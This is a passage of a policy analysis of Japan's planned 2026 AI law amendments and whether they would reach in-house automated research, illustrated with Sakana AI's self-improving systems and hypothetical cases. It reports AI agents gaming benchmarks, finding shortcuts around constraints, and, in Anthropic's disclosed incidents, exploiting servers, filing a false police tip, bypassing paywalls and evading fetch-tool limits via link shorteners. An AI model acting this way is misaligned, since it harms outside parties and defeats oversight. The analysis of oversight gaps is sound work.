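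The second version starts from a broad topic. A language model writes short research proposals, each with a hypothesis, a list of experiments and the likely risks, and searches a database of papers to check that each idea is new. Its instructions are to propose only work that an academic laboratory has the resources to do.

A manager agent then takes the idea through four stages. The first produces a simple working prototype, the second tunes its settings, the third runs the main experiments, and the fourth removes or changes parts of the method to find out which ones matter. Within each stage, a model writes a plan and the code for it, and the system runs the code immediately. If the code crashes, the system stores the error message and may try to repair the code later. If the code works, the system can create several refined versions and run them in parallel, so the experiments form a branching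 tree. Another model picks the best branch to carry into the next stage.

A model that can read images also checks for unclear labels and misleading graphs, and if a check fails, the system sends the experiment back for repair. It then drafts the whole paper and revises it with a reasoning model such as OpenAI's o1. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the code, and OpenAI's GPT-4o gave the feedback and summarised the results.

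The system took between several hours and 15 hours, the team's limit, to produce a paper. It also needs little computation by industry standards. For its best-known paper, it trained small networks on made-up arithmetic problems, so a rule that applies only to very large training runs would not have covered the work.

To test the second version, the team submitted three of its papers to a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, with the organisers' prior agreement. Reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions might come from an AI, but not which ones, and could decline to review such papers. One of the three papers scored 6, 7 and 6 out of 10, above the acceptance threshold and in roughly the top 45 percent of submissions. The other two fell short of the threshold. The team then withdrew the successful paper, as it had promised, because researchers had not yet settled how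 to treat papers written entirely by AI.

People did not edit the text, code or results, but they chose which ideas to pursue and which papers to submit. The system proposed about forty ideas. The team picked three, ran each several times and submitted the best paper from each set. Yamada and colleagues compare this to a professor deciding which students' work is ready to submit. They wanted to know whether the system could get one paper through review, and did not measure how often it would. Because the papers were selected this way, one success in three submissions overstates what a typical run produced. Workshops are also easier to get into than main conferences, accepting around 60 to 80 percent of papers instead of 20 to 30 percent. The team judged that none of its three papers was good enough for a leading conference.

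The successful paper reported that a change to training, expected to help a network combine familiar pieces in new ways, made little difference and sometimes did harm. Reviewers liked its candour but wanted a better explanation of the idea and tests on more kinds of network. When the team examined the code, it found a more serious problem than those the reviewers had raised, which was that about 57 percent of the data overlapped between the training and test sets. This could make the results unreliable. The paper also contained a misreading of one of its graphs, and the system sometimes got citations wrong.

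The overlap shows how finished work can hide problems. The reviewers had the complete paper, but their main criticisms concerned other things. To judge whether a company's automated research was sound, an official would also need the code and the records of the runs, including those the company threw away.

On 26 March 2026, *Nature* published a paper on the AI Scientist, which gave the project much more prominence in the scientific literature than a withdrawn workshop paper did. Yamada and colleagues had expected newer language models to overcome many of the second version's faults. The models in their test are now old, so its results are weak evidence of how well the same loop would work today.

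### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Unlike the AI Scientist, which does research on other networks, the Darwin Gödel Machine works on itself. It is named after Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a hypothetical program that would rewrite its own code whenever it could prove that the change was an improvement. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* explains that such proofs are not practical for real AI systems. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) used tests instead in *Darwin Gödel Machine*. The project was a collaboration between Sakana AI, the University of British Columbia (UBC) and the Vector Institute in Canada.

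The process starts with one simple coding agent, which can run commands and edit files. In each round:

1. The system selects an agent from its archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants.
2. That agent reads the logs of its own test results and proposes a new feature.
3. It writes the feature into a copy of its own code, which creates a new agent.
4. The new agent takes a coding test, starting with ten tasks and continuing with more if it does well.
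5. The system adds the new agent to the archive if it runs and can still edit code.

An agent can enter the archive even if it scores worse than its parent. Zhang and colleagues wanted to keep such agents because an idea that is useless now may become valuable after a later change.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 percent of tasks on SWE-bench, a test of fixing problems in real software, up from 20 percent at the start. In a separate run on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. The agents had given themselves better editing tools, ways to handle long texts, and a kind of peer review. Some of the gain came from self-improvement, because the system did worse when the original agent made all the changes. It also did worse without the archive, when each round could build only on the latest agent.

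The underlying language models did not change. The agents used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write all the modifications and for the SWE-bench test, and OpenAI's o3-mini for the Polyglot test. They rewrote the tools and instructions around these models but could not alter the rules for selecting parent agents or maintaining the archive. Zhang and colleagues suggest that future agents could also rewrite their training scripts and train a new model, but left this for future work because it would take much more computation.

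Even so, the scores more than doubled without anyone training or releasing a new model. A regulator that watched only for new models would have missed the improvement.

The method depends on the assumption that an agent that does better on coding tests is also better at improving itself. This is plausible because self-improvement here is a coding task. But an agent can also score higher by exploiting a weakness in the test, and the loop would then be more likely to select that agent as a parent.

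Other teams have since developed the idea, so this kind of work is no longer limited to Sakana AI. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, a 2026 survey, describes two systems that it credits to other teams. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, a successor to the original, judges an agent partly by how productive its descendants are, and Live-SWE-Agent changes its own tools while working on a task. Since the original code is public, any developer can also run it in-house with a stronger model without disclosing it.

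### ShinkaEvolve and the systems of 2026

ShinkaEvolve, from 2025, uses language models to write variations of a program and builds on the better ones. It filters out variations that are too similar to earlier ones, so it wastes fewer tests. Sakana AI reports that ShinkaEvolve solved a hard optimisation problem with only 150 attempts. The system also found a new training formula that helps spread work across "mixture-of-experts" models, which send each piece of text to a few specialised parts of the network. This is a direct example of automated AI research, because the result is a better way to train AI.

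Another agent, ALE-Agent, beat 804 human participants in a contest on difficult optimisation problems, using $1,300 of computation. In Digital Red Queen, a 2026 project with MIT, language models wrote programs that fight for control of a simulated computer. Each new program had to beat its predecessors, and over time the programs tended to do better against human-written programs they had not faced before. The company sees this as a basis for research on cyber defence.

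Some of the research on combining models has already become a product, Fugu. Sakana AI's *Sakana Fugu* describes it as a language model that can call on many others, including copies of itself, to work on a task. A version for cyber defence followed in July 2026. The company's *Introducing Fugu-Cyber* reports a success rate of 86.9 percent on a test called CyberGym, comparable to those of specialised models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Sakana AI's own security researchers later cautioned that such scores may not carry over to real company networks.

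In June 2026 Sakana AI brought much of this work together in a Recursive Self-Improvement Lab, or RSI Lab. In recursive self-improvement, an AI system improves itself and then uses its new abilities to make further improvements. The lab's task is "redesigning the AI development process itself with AI", and in a recruitment notice Sakana AI asks for engineers who can run automated code generation on a very large scale. The plan has four phases: models designed to work as agents, an AI Scientist built on them, agents that rewrite and test the models they run on, and finally self-improving AI that smaller countries and institutions can afford.

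Sakana AI argues that clever methods can make up for a shortage of computers. In its funding statement, it presents this approach as the right course for a country with limited resources. The company also questions whether current spending on computation can last. In *AIs that program themselves*, Riethmüller doubts that self-improvement will cancel out the advantage of the largest data centres, and notes that many other AI companies are experimenting with it too. If Sakana AI is right, though, governments will find automated research harder to spot, because a company could do it without an enormous data centre.

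At a symposium on 26 October 2026, the company announced a series of language models, provisionally called Sawara, that it will train from scratch. It hopes to release a small one in spring 2027. Ha also said that the company would refine its models in a loop of self-improvement run by the AI Scientist (Sakana AI, 2026). Automated research would then improve the models themselves, not only the tools around them. This is still a plan without published results.

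### Whose models they were and who could watch

How a government could learn of each system depends on who made the underlying model, whether the system was shared outside the company, and what outsiders could see of the internal work.

| System | Underlying model | Released or sold? | What outsiders could see |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist-v2 | Models from Anthropic and OpenAI | Code free to download | The three workshop papers, the code and data from the experiments |
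| Darwin Gödel Machine | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and o3-mini for one test | Code free to download | The paper and the code |
| ShinkaEvolve | Probably other companies' models | Code free to download | Published results and the code |
| Fugu | Sakana AI's directing model and a pool of others | Sold as an online service | Answers to customers and benchmark scores |
| Namazu Small | NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Nano, with further training by Sakana AI | Announced in November 2026, with a version for customers' own computers planned | Sample answers and benchmark scores |
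| Sawara | Sakana AI's own | Small version planned for spring 2027 | The announced plan |

The entry for ShinkaEvolve is inferred from the date, since Sakana AI did not announce its move into training models from scratch until a year later.

Sakana AI has been unusually open about its research code, but the code shows how a system works, not what it has done inside the company. For the AI Scientist, the team also released data from the workshop experiment. The data are much better evidence, but they cover work that the team had already decided to make public.

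Anthropic and OpenAI, which supplied the models, may have seen more. They do not publish the weights of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o or o3-mini, so the researchers had to send their requests to outside servers. In both the AI Scientist and the Darwin Gödel Machine, the requests included results from earlier steps, such as error messages or test logs. A supplier that kept and examined the requests could in principle have reconstructed much of a run, but it would first have had to separate them from other customers' requests. Nothing suggests that either company tried.

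An open model such as Nemotron removes even this possibility, because a company can run it on its own computers. Sawara would remove it too. The Japanese government wants its AI industry to depend less on foreign suppliers, and as Sakana AI does so, fewer outsiders will be able to notice what its research agents are doing.

### Failures the company has disclosed

In early 2025 Sakana AI had to retract speed-ups it had claimed for the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that writes faster code for NVIDIA's chips. In an item on Sakana AI's list of posts, the chief executive discusses the company's mistaken paper, acting too hastily, and the problem of AI cheating. A later post describes work on a more robust benchmark.

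The episode shows why the Darwin Gödel Machine's reliance on test scores is risky. A system that searches for a high score may find a fault in the scoring, and the people running it may mistake the result for a discovery. Outsiders can check a speed-up once a company has published it, but if a developer used the same faulty code only in-house, the error could pass into its next system before anyone noticed.

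Some outside observers have become wary of the company's announcements. According to the 2025 article *Sakana AI Promises Better AI by Teaching Large Language Models*, several of its big claims had not survived peer review. The article is about a different system, and the remark is too brief to identify the results in question. Still, it is a reason to prefer the papers, which include comparisons and state their limits, to the company's summaries of them.

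When it opened the RSI Lab, Sakana AI listed three kinds of failure from its first two years of work on self-improving systems. Evolutionary loops had drifted from the conditions they were meant for. Some self-modifications had passed benchmarks and then failed in real use. Agents had found shortcuts around the constraints people gave them. The company called these failures the central engineering problem of self-improvement, not rare exceptions. Its new Security Research Group repeated the point about constraints in November 2026.

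This is a frank admission for a company trying to sell agents to banks and the military. But the list does not show which systems had these failures, how many there were, or how serious they were. "Finding a shortcut" could mean that an agent skipped part of a test, or that it got around a limit meant to keep it away from other computers. A government would need to respond very differently to each.

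### Safeguards and safety policy

Zhang and colleagues ran the Darwin Gödel Machine in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can access, and had people oversee the experiments. They also kept a traceable record of the agents' self-modifications, so researchers could find the change that introduced a fault and go back to an earlier version. The agents could not change the rules for selecting and keeping agents. This gave people some control over the direction of the search, although Zhang and colleagues describe lifting this restriction as a possible next step.

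The precautions in the AI Scientist's workshop test mainly protected people outside the team. UBC's research ethics board approved the study, the workshop's organisers knew about it, and the team promised to label AI-written papers clearly. The board was an outside check, but such boards exist to protect research participants, who in this case were the workshop's reviewers, so a company that kept the papers to itself would have had no reviewers to protect.

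Riethmüller reports that the RSI Lab has promised to publish openly, including negative results, and to build verifiable safety mechanisms into its self-improvement loops. Publishing negative results would be particularly useful, because companies have little commercial reason to describe experiments that went wrong. The promise of verifiable mechanisms is less informative until the company says who will verify them.

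The Security Research Group, which Ha leads with Akihiro Umegai, announced in November 2026 that it was still defining its release policy. In the meantime, it will share research papers, benchmarks and advice for defenders, withhold material that attackers could use directly, and use the proper channels to report vulnerabilities it finds. These principles cover what the group shares with outsiders and would not by themselves limit what an agent may do inside the company.

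The group's research questions come closer to that. It asks how to restrict an agent's authority to its task, how to trace why the agent acted, and how to check an automated repair against criteria that the automation cannot rewrite. A laboratory whose agents modify their own code needs answers to all three questions. But the group plans to begin with agents for cyber defence, and it presents the questions as open.

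Sakana AI does not appear to have published a company-wide safety policy covering, for example, which new AI ability would make it stop a research run or whom it would then inform. Its unpublished paper for the working group may cover these points.

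## The 2026 plan to add duties and penalties to the Act

The working group that received Sakana AI's unpublished paper has outlined what would be the first AI-specific penalties in Japanese law. Companies that provide very capable AI in Japan would have to take safety measures, report grave harm and answer the government's questions, and the government could punish companies that refused. On 11 November 2026 the group had not yet decided how to treat research, development and the provision of services. A week later it drafted its proposals to apply to service providers. Under that wording, a developer would have no new duties for a model it never offers to anyone.

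### A review the Act provided for

Article 2 of the Act's supplementary provisions directs the government to examine how the Act is working, in light of international trends and social and economic change, and to take any measures it finds necessary. The study group whose report led to the Act had similarly recommended, in the official summary of its interim report, that the government keep studying the system to deal with future risks.

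The review began less than 14 months after the Act came fully into force. On 26 October, the government's expert panel on AI received the plans for the working group, as reported in 日本時事新聞's *政府のAI戦略専門調査会、2030年の「AX」像の試案を提示 AI法改正の議論や指標づくりへ作業部会* (2026). The plans arose from concern that high-performance AI might endanger people's lives through misuse or unexpected behaviour. The group was to consider responses, including changes to existing law.

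It has seven members: three professors, two lawyers, the head of the AI company ABEJA and a representative of the business federation Keidanren. At the first meeting, on 28 October, Akihisa Shiozaki, a state minister at the Cabinet Office, told them that debating only whether to tighten or loosen regulation was no longer enough. His party, the Liberal Democratic Party, had already been moving in that direction. Its May white paper, *AIホワイトペーパー2.0* (2026), has a section on moving from the "strength of regulation" to the "design of trust".

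The members were divided. According to 日本時事新聞, one opinion was that AI law should not cover every risk, because privacy rules and industry laws already deal with many. Another was that companies hold back if they cannot tell whether a rule applies to them. But someone raised the possibility of emergency orders where public safety is at stake, and of direct penalties, which punish the harmful conduct itself. Members also discussed open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and what the state can do when nobody knows who developed one.

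On 11 November, the secretariat presented a draft that included a duty to take safety measures, reports to the government, recommendations, and orders backed by penalties. On 18 November, members considered a fuller outline by circulating papers rather than meeting in person. The outline of the bill itself followed on 27 November. The government wants to finalise the bill early and submit it to the Diet, according to the Jiji Press report *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties*. The target is the 2027 ordinary session, which would normally open in mid-January, according to *Japan Gives Its AI Law Teeth* (Faisal, 2026).

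### What a company would have to do

The first item in the 18 November outline, according to 日本時事新聞, is a duty to take measures that keep people safe from AI's risks. The working group did not specify the measures. Jiji's account of the later outline mentions preventing cyberattacks, and Faisal adds that providers of AI with offensive hacking abilities would have duties to verify their users and refuse requests that amount to an attack.

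Those two precautions are about customers. A laboratory already knows who its researchers are, and its agents may go wrong even if nobody asks them to attack anything. For in-house research, the useful measures would be limits on which systems an agent can reach and a reliable way to stop it. The duty is so general that the government could still write such measures into the detailed rules.

The group split the second item, reporting, into two duties. A provider would have to report grave harm on its own initiative and also report when the government demanded it. The group considered it essential that the government can collect information quickly when grave harm has occurred or might occur, so that it can decide what to do.

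The phrase "might occur" goes further than Article 16, which lets officials analyse a case only after an infringement. The new demand would also be backed by a penalty. A company could no longer refuse to answer just because nothing had happened yet.

The duty to report without being asked is narrower. It covers grave harm that has occurred, so it would not cover an alarming experimental result if no grave harm followed. Officials would have to learn about the experiment some other way before they could demand a report.

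Next come recommendations and orders. The government could recommend that a provider improve its safety measures, and then order it to do so.

The last item is a larger role for Japan AISI. The group's outline describes the institute as already carrying out safety evaluations of models, which overstates its work, judging by the Cabinet Office's own assessment in April. According to Faisal, the institute would measure an AI's capabilities and judge whether its provider's safeguards are adequate. If he is right, the institute would need evidence strong enough to support an order that a company might challenge in court, which is much harder than publishing a guide.

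### Penalties for refusing, and how large they might be

The working group decided against penalties for anything a company does or fails to do in researching, developing or using AI. It preferred indirect penalties, which would apply when a company refuses to submit a report or disobeys the government.

Suppose a provider sells a model that is good at breaking into computers and has almost no safeguards. That would breach the safety duty, but would not by itself lead to a penalty. The government could demand a report, then recommend better safeguards and, if the provider did nothing, order them. It could punish the provider only for withholding the report or disobeying the order.

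The accounts differ slightly on whether ignoring a recommendation would be penalized. In one passage of the outline, as 日本時事新聞 reported it, the group would penalize this, but the outline's list of items for the law includes penalties only for breaching the reporting duty or an order. Jiji and Faisal also describe penalties for disobeying orders. Penalizing breaches of orders but not of recommendations is the more likely design, because a recommendation is normally a form of administrative guidance and a fine for declining one would be odd.

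The 18 November outline did not specify the type or size of the penalties. Faisal reports fines of up to ¥100 million (about $628,000) for businesses that disobey orders and up to a year in prison for individuals. He also describes penalties for false reports, on-site inspections of companies with inadequate safeguards, and a power to publish the names of companies that ignore recommendations or orders.

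These details are best treated as provisional until the government publishes the bill. Jiji's report on the same outline mentions none of them, and inspections were not among the working group's five items. The details are still plausible, because Japan's privacy law also allows inspections and sets the same two maximums for disobeying an order from the privacy regulator. The government may have used that law as a model.

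The reported maximum fine of ¥100 million would be modest by foreign standards. The secretariat's comparison for the working group listed fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million under the EU's AI Act, and civil penalties of up to $1 million under American state laws such as California's. A company that badly wanted to keep its research secret might be willing to pay ¥100 million. Sakana AI, a small company in the field, raised more than 200 times that amount in its last funding round.

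The other reported powers would be harder to ignore. Executives may worry a good deal about prison, even if it is unlikely. Inspections would also let officials check for themselves when a written answer is vague. But who the law covers would determine whether inspectors could enter the research department or only examine the systems behind a product.

### Which AI would be powerful enough

For the second meeting, the secretariat sorted AI by whether its performance exceeds a certain level and whether the risk is one of a few specified ones. It saw a strong need for binding law only where both conditions hold, and would leave everything else to existing laws and guidelines. In the 18 November outline, the specified risks are cyberattacks, terrorism and unexpected behaviour that seriously disrupt society.

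An unreleased model that is very good at finding security holes belongs in the high-ability, high-risk corner of this grid, even though it has no customers. The exclusion of in-house models therefore came from a later step, when the secretariat moved from deciding what kind of AI to regulate to deciding whom to regulate.

To place a model on the grid, somebody has to measure its performance. The secretariat's comparison showed two foreign thresholds based on computation:

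- The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took at least 10²⁵ operations.
- California and some other American states set their line for "frontier models" at 10²⁶ operations, ten times higher.

Developers can count operations during training, so they can know which category a model falls in before anybody uses it. But a speaker at the first meeting pointed out that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability will fall over time, so Japan would also need categories based on measured ability. Automated research strengthens the case for these, since a count of training operations would not have reflected any of the Darwin Gödel Machine's gains.

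The working group has not chosen a figure. In its outline, it aimed to cover AI whose abilities could play a central part in causing serious harm, and it suggested exempting services that carry little risk by design, such as those built for one narrow purpose. Abilities are harder to establish than operations. Japan AISI would need the developer's help to test an unreleased model, and without a test the government may not be able to show that the model is capable enough for the law to apply.

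The group's second criterion is use in Japan. It reasoned that a Japanese law should cover only services that could do serious harm in Japan, and that companies need to be able to tell that they have a duty. A foreign service would be covered if people in Japan used it "to a certain extent", a phrase the group did not define. Faisal reports that the government would designate companies based on the size of their user base and the performance of their products. Companies would then know whether they were covered, but an in-house model has no user base.

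### Providers, developers and the models they keep

On 11 November, the secretariat distinguished people who provide AI as a service from those who use it. It thought existing criminal law and industry rules already covered much of what users do, with soft law for the rest. It found no similar coverage for providers and gave priority to rules for them. A laboratory that runs its own model for its own staff doesn't fit well into either group. If it counts as a user, it remains subject mostly to the voluntary rules that already apply to it.

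The secretariat still planned to work out how to regulate each stage of research, development and provision. IT之家's *日本政府考虑对前沿AI失控行为设立处罚措施* (2026), a Chinese technology site's summary of a Kyodo report, likewise says the government had yet to decide which parts of the business to cover: basic research, the development of foundation models or services for users. A week later, the working group used the term "AI service provider", meaning someone who provides information-processing services that use AI. The outline, as reported by 日本時事新聞, contains no reason for limiting the rules to services except the general view that regulating development and use as such would be inappropriate.

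Accounts of the later bill outline differ in wording. IT之家's *日本拟修改人工智能法* (2026), also based on Kyodo, describes duties for companies that "develop and operate" high-performance AI and lists loss of control among the threats. That wording sounds much closer to covering developers' internal research.

| Date | Account | Companies covered | Threats mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 November | Secretariat's draft, in 日本時事新聞 | AI companies that meet certain criteria, providers first | "Specified risks" |
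| 18 November | Working group's outline, in 日本時事新聞 | Providers of AI services used in Japan to a certain extent | Cyberattacks, terrorism, unexpected behaviour |
| 27 November | Jiji Press | Providers of advanced AI services; "AI operators" for incident reports | Cyberattacks |
| Late November | IT之家, after Kyodo | Companies that develop and operate high-performance AI | Loss of control, among others |
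| Late November | Faisal | AI developers designated as "specified service providers" | Cyberattacks |

The provider wording is better supported because it is the only one that comes with a definition from the working group, and Jiji used it again nine days later for the bill outline. Faisal writes of developers, but they would come under the law as service providers, partly because of how many users they have. The phrase in IT之家 is a Chinese translation of a news agency's summary. It accurately describes OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies Jiji thought the government had in mind, since both develop models and run services, but it is probably a description of what they do rather than the legal test.

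Still, the verbs that drafters in the Cabinet Office choose could determine whether the bill covers internal research. A company that trains a model and runs it only for its researchers both develops and operates it. If the bill itself used "develop" and "operate", and dropped the condition about users, it could cover that company without a special clause on research.

The phrase "unexpected behaviour" does not settle whether the law would cover internal research, because it describes a risk, and the law would apply only to companies in the group with duties. The working group could be very worried about AI that escapes its developer's control and still have written a law that applies only once the developer opens the AI to customers.

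A company that sells one model and keeps a stronger one in-house is a harder case. If it counts as a provider, its duties could cover everything it runs or only the service on sale, and the outline supports both readings. On performance, the group wrote of limiting the rules to *providers* of sufficiently capable AI, which suggests that the duties apply to the company as a whole. On use in Japan, it wrote of limiting the rules to *services* that could do serious harm there, and of covering foreign companies' services, which suggests that the duties apply only to the service on sale.

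The service reading seems more natural for the duty to take safety measures, because the group tied it to risks from AI that people in Japan use. It is less clear whether that reading fits demands for reports. If the government thought a provider's research agents might cause grave harm, it could argue that information about them was "necessary" to decide on a response. The provider would answer that the law is about its services. It might also point to the group's promise to handle trade secrets with care, and to its acknowledgment that the techniques behind high-performance models are often secret.

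The outline is also limited in how it treats companies that build on another company's model. The group thought the upstream provider should take the safety measures, and was wary of giving the same duties to a company that merely includes an already regulated AI in its own service. That is fair to a shop that offers a chatbot, but the Darwin Gödel Machine shows how much a research group can add to a model it only pays to use. The upstream provider designed its safeguards for the model, and they may not be enough for an agent that rewrites the tools around that model.

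### What the companies asked for

Only three of the six companies at the 11 November hearing have positions that are publicly known in any detail. The papers from Sakana AI and OpenAI remain unpublished, and 日本時事新聞 could not extract the text of NTT's.

Anthropic's Japanese arm was the most willing to accept binding rules, as long as they covered only developers of the most advanced models. It listed reports of serious incidents and a risk report every six months. It also wanted every country to accept the same evaluation of a model and the same report.

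The half-yearly report is the most relevant of these ideas for internal research. A company would have to file it on schedule, whether or not it had released anything or had an accident, and officials would not need to know in advance what to ask. The report would help only if it had to cover models the company keeps internal. The working group's outline does not include a regular report like this.

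Google wanted the government to avoid a "rigid" approach and duties that apply before a company provides an AI. It also wanted incident reporting to fit in with the existing system for cyber incidents and to be limited to cases such as those that had caused serious damage in Japan. If Japan followed these suggestions, a company would have no duties for a model it used only in-house, apart from reporting such incidents. It would not have to tell the Japanese government about an accident in a Californian laboratory unless the accident did serious damage in Japan.

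Google has a reasonable case against duties before release, because they can delay a product and officials may not have the expertise to judge it. Google also wants safety standards to apply to every company, regardless of its size, its home country or whether it publishes its models' weights. This would cover smaller firms that Anthropic's proposal might leave out. But Google's request, as reported, does not distinguish between asking permission to develop a model and telling the government that it exists.

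SB Intuitions, a SoftBank group company, was mainly concerned with fairness and the burden on companies. It asked the government to demand only the information it needs and not to make submitting trade secrets too burdensome. It also warned that if the rules had no effect on services run from abroad, the burden would fall on companies that take precautions in Japan.

The outline accommodates much of this. The group wanted the rules to fit with those abroad, avoid procedures that duplicate other laws, protect secrets, and cover foreign services. The duty to report grave harm after it occurs is also close to what Google proposed, but the government's power to demand reports when harm is only possible goes further.

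Without Sakana AI's paper, the public has no record of what Japan's best-known developer of automated research told the group about such research. The company may have asked for freedom to experiment or proposed its own safeguards. The group's members could consider its views, but outside researchers cannot check whether the provider wording was a response to those views.

### Should the duties cover research?

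The working group's general reason for leaving research alone is that it saw no need to change Japan's basic policy of promoting AI research and use to make the country more competitive. A start-up that had to explain each experiment to an official would probably run fewer experiments. The group wanted new law only where AI brings unknown risks that existing law cannot handle, or where harm on an unprecedented scale is becoming a concrete possibility.

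Enforcement abroad is a more serious obstacle. The government has some leverage over a foreign company that sells a service in Japan, though how to make foreign companies comply was still unresolved after the November meetings. It has much less leverage over a foreign laboratory that sells nothing there. A duty on research could therefore fall most heavily on Sakana AI, NTT and SB Intuitions without reaching some of the strongest models in the world, which would justify SB Intuitions' complaint about unequal burdens.

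A service has a launch date and users, so its start is also easier to identify than the point at which a research model becomes dangerous. A model in training may gain an ability between one week's tests and the next. Companies could find it hard to know when a model had become dangerous, which was one of the worries raised at the first meeting.

However, someone at that same meeting remarked that no law regulates model development and experiments. Two of the dangers that led to the review can arise at that stage: an agent with internet access can behave unexpectedly before it has any customers, and thieves can steal an unreleased model that helps with cyberattacks. A law for providers also gives a company that finds the duties burdensome a reason to sell a weaker model and keep the stronger one for its own staff.

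The group's choice of indirect penalties weakens its case for leaving research out. Most objections to regulating research are about rules that forbid it or require permission first, and a duty to answer questions does neither. A company could run any experiment it liked and would face a penalty only if it refused to tell the government about it or disobeyed an order.

The case for extending the safety duties to research is fairly weak for now, because nobody has worked out what the duties would require or how Japan would enforce them abroad. The case for extending the reporting duties is much stronger. The government could limit them to companies it already designates for their services, and ask those companies to include their in-house models in a regular report like the one Anthropic proposed. A designated company would know that the duty applied to it, and a foreign one would risk losing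 Japanese customers if it refused. Trade secrets would still need protection, but the working group has already accepted that need for reports about services.

Even this version would not cover a company that only does research, because the company offers no service that the government could use to designate it. To cover such a company, the Diet would have to define it by what it develops, and the government would need a way to find it.

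## Three cases of internal use tested against the rules

The three cases are hypothetical. In the first, Sakana AI runs a research project of a kind it has never announced. In the second, some mishaps that Anthropic disclosed in October 2026 happen in Japan instead. The third applies Anthropic's published research figures to a foreign developer with an office in Tokyo. No court or ministry has applied the AI Promotion Act to facts like these, so the legal conclusions are one reading of the texts, and a ministry's lawyers might disagree.

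The working group's outline of 18 November 2026 ("the draft") can be read narrowly, so that a provider's duties cover only the services it offers in Japan, or broadly, so that they cover everything the company runs, including models it keeps for its own staff.

### Case one: a self-improving agent at Sakana AI

Suppose Sakana AI builds a successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine, its coding agent that rewrites its own tools. The new agent runs on the company's servers for several months, using another company's language model, and becomes much better at machine learning research. Sakana AI doesn't publish a paper, release code or sell anything from the project.

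The Act covers all of this because Sakana AI is both an institute and an operator. Officials might use an Article 16 questionnaire to ask which files the agent can change, whether it can reach the internet, who approves a change before the next round, and how the agent performs on tests that were not used to select it.

Officials would have good grounds for the last question, given the failures that Sakana AI disclosed when it opened its RSI Lab.

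Sakana AI could decline to answer, or it could reply truthfully that it uses agents in research under human supervision and give no further detail. An outright refusal would be hard to reconcile with Article 7, but the company would face no consequences for it.

The AI Guidelines for Business also apply, since Sakana AI would be both the agent's developer and its business user. Under them, the company should keep logs and limit the agent's permissions. The Hiroshima Process code is harder to apply because its entry on self-replication and training refers to "models". This agent copies its own code and edits the copy, but the underlying model stays the same, so a company that took the word literally could decide that the risk does not arise. It is more sensible to apply the entry to the whole system, since the code is for developers of advanced AI *systems*, and a program that produces edited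 copies of itself is close to what the entry describes.

Officials would know from Sakana AI's job advertisements for engineers that the company does this kind of work, but they would not know about this particular agent or notice when it became worth asking about.

How far the draft reaches depends largely on how Sakana AI gets the model. If it rents a closed model, its requests go to the supplier's servers, and the supplier is providing an AI service to a customer in Japan. If that model is capable enough, the supplier would have to take safety measures and answer the government's demands for reports. The supplier could describe the requests it received but might not know what Sakana AI did with the code the model returned.

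If Sakana AI instead downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own machines, there may be no service. The model's developer has published a file, and Sakana AI provides nothing to anyone through this project. Sakana AI's products might still make it a provider, but on the narrow reading its duties would cover only those products. On the broad reading, officials could demand a report about the agent, but only if they thought grave harm had occurred or might occur. An agent that keeps getting better at research doesn't obviously meet that condition.

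If a company switched from a rented model to a downloaded one, this would fit the government's wish for less dependence on foreign suppliers, but it would also take the company's research further from the draft's reach.

### Case two: a test agent that acts on an outside website

Developers often let agents use the web during tests, so an internal test can affect people who have never heard of the company. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of behaviour by its model Claude:

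- It exploited a basic flaw in some software to run commands on a server.
- It submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have.
- It worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee.
- It used link-shortening services to get around limits in its own tool for fetching web pages.

Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic notified each agency, briefed the White House and judged that the cases had minimal real-world impact. It has also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026).

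Now suppose a developer in Tokyo tests an unreleased agent and the agent does the same four things to Japanese websites. Officials could ask about the developer's testing practices in a trend survey, as in the first case. Giving a poorly supervised agent live access to the web could well count as an inappropriate method, so they could also analyse the incident itself under Article 16, but only if it infringed someone's rights or interests. Whether it did depends on which of the four actions they examine.

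Running commands on a private company's server probably qualifies, even if nothing breaks. So does taking data that the owner charges for. The false police tip in the American case is less clear. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reported that one of Anthropic's models wrote "I may have information regarding this case" on a police tip form about an unsolved murder. A false tip that named an innocent person would infringe that person's interests. A vague one would mostly waste police time, which probably doesn't infringe a citizen's rights.

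The use of link shorteners most clearly fails the test. The agent got around a limit that its own developer had set, but nobody outside was hurt, so there would be no case to analyse. Under Article 16, officials could ask about it only as part of a general survey. Yet this is arguably the most useful of the four behaviours to know about for anyone worried about control over research agents, because a laboratory that lets agents run experiments overnight relies on such limits.

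Existing law is stronger here than in the other two cases. Japan has a statute against unauthorised computer access, and police who suspect a crime can seek a warrant, which a company can't refuse. But criminal offences generally require intent, and no person meant the agent to break in. The server's owner could also sue for damages if it found out who was responsible.

The hard part is finding out that an internal test was responsible. A website's owner may see a strange visitor in the site's records, but those records are unlikely to show that it was an agent in a company's internal test. The model submitted the false tip in July, and Philadelphia's police learned where it had come from when Anthropic told them on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI*.

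Sometimes the developer doesn't know either. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four more serious incidents, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 test transcripts. The search missed a batch containing the fourth incident, which occurred in January 2026 and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The company discovered it only in August.

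It did so while gathering transcripts to share with METR, the outside evaluator. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged, and found nothing else as severe. An outside request gives a developer another reason to look through its records, and the developer may find something it had missed even if the person asking has no particular incident in mind. This is a good reason for Japanese officials to ask developers about their internal tests before suspecting a problem.

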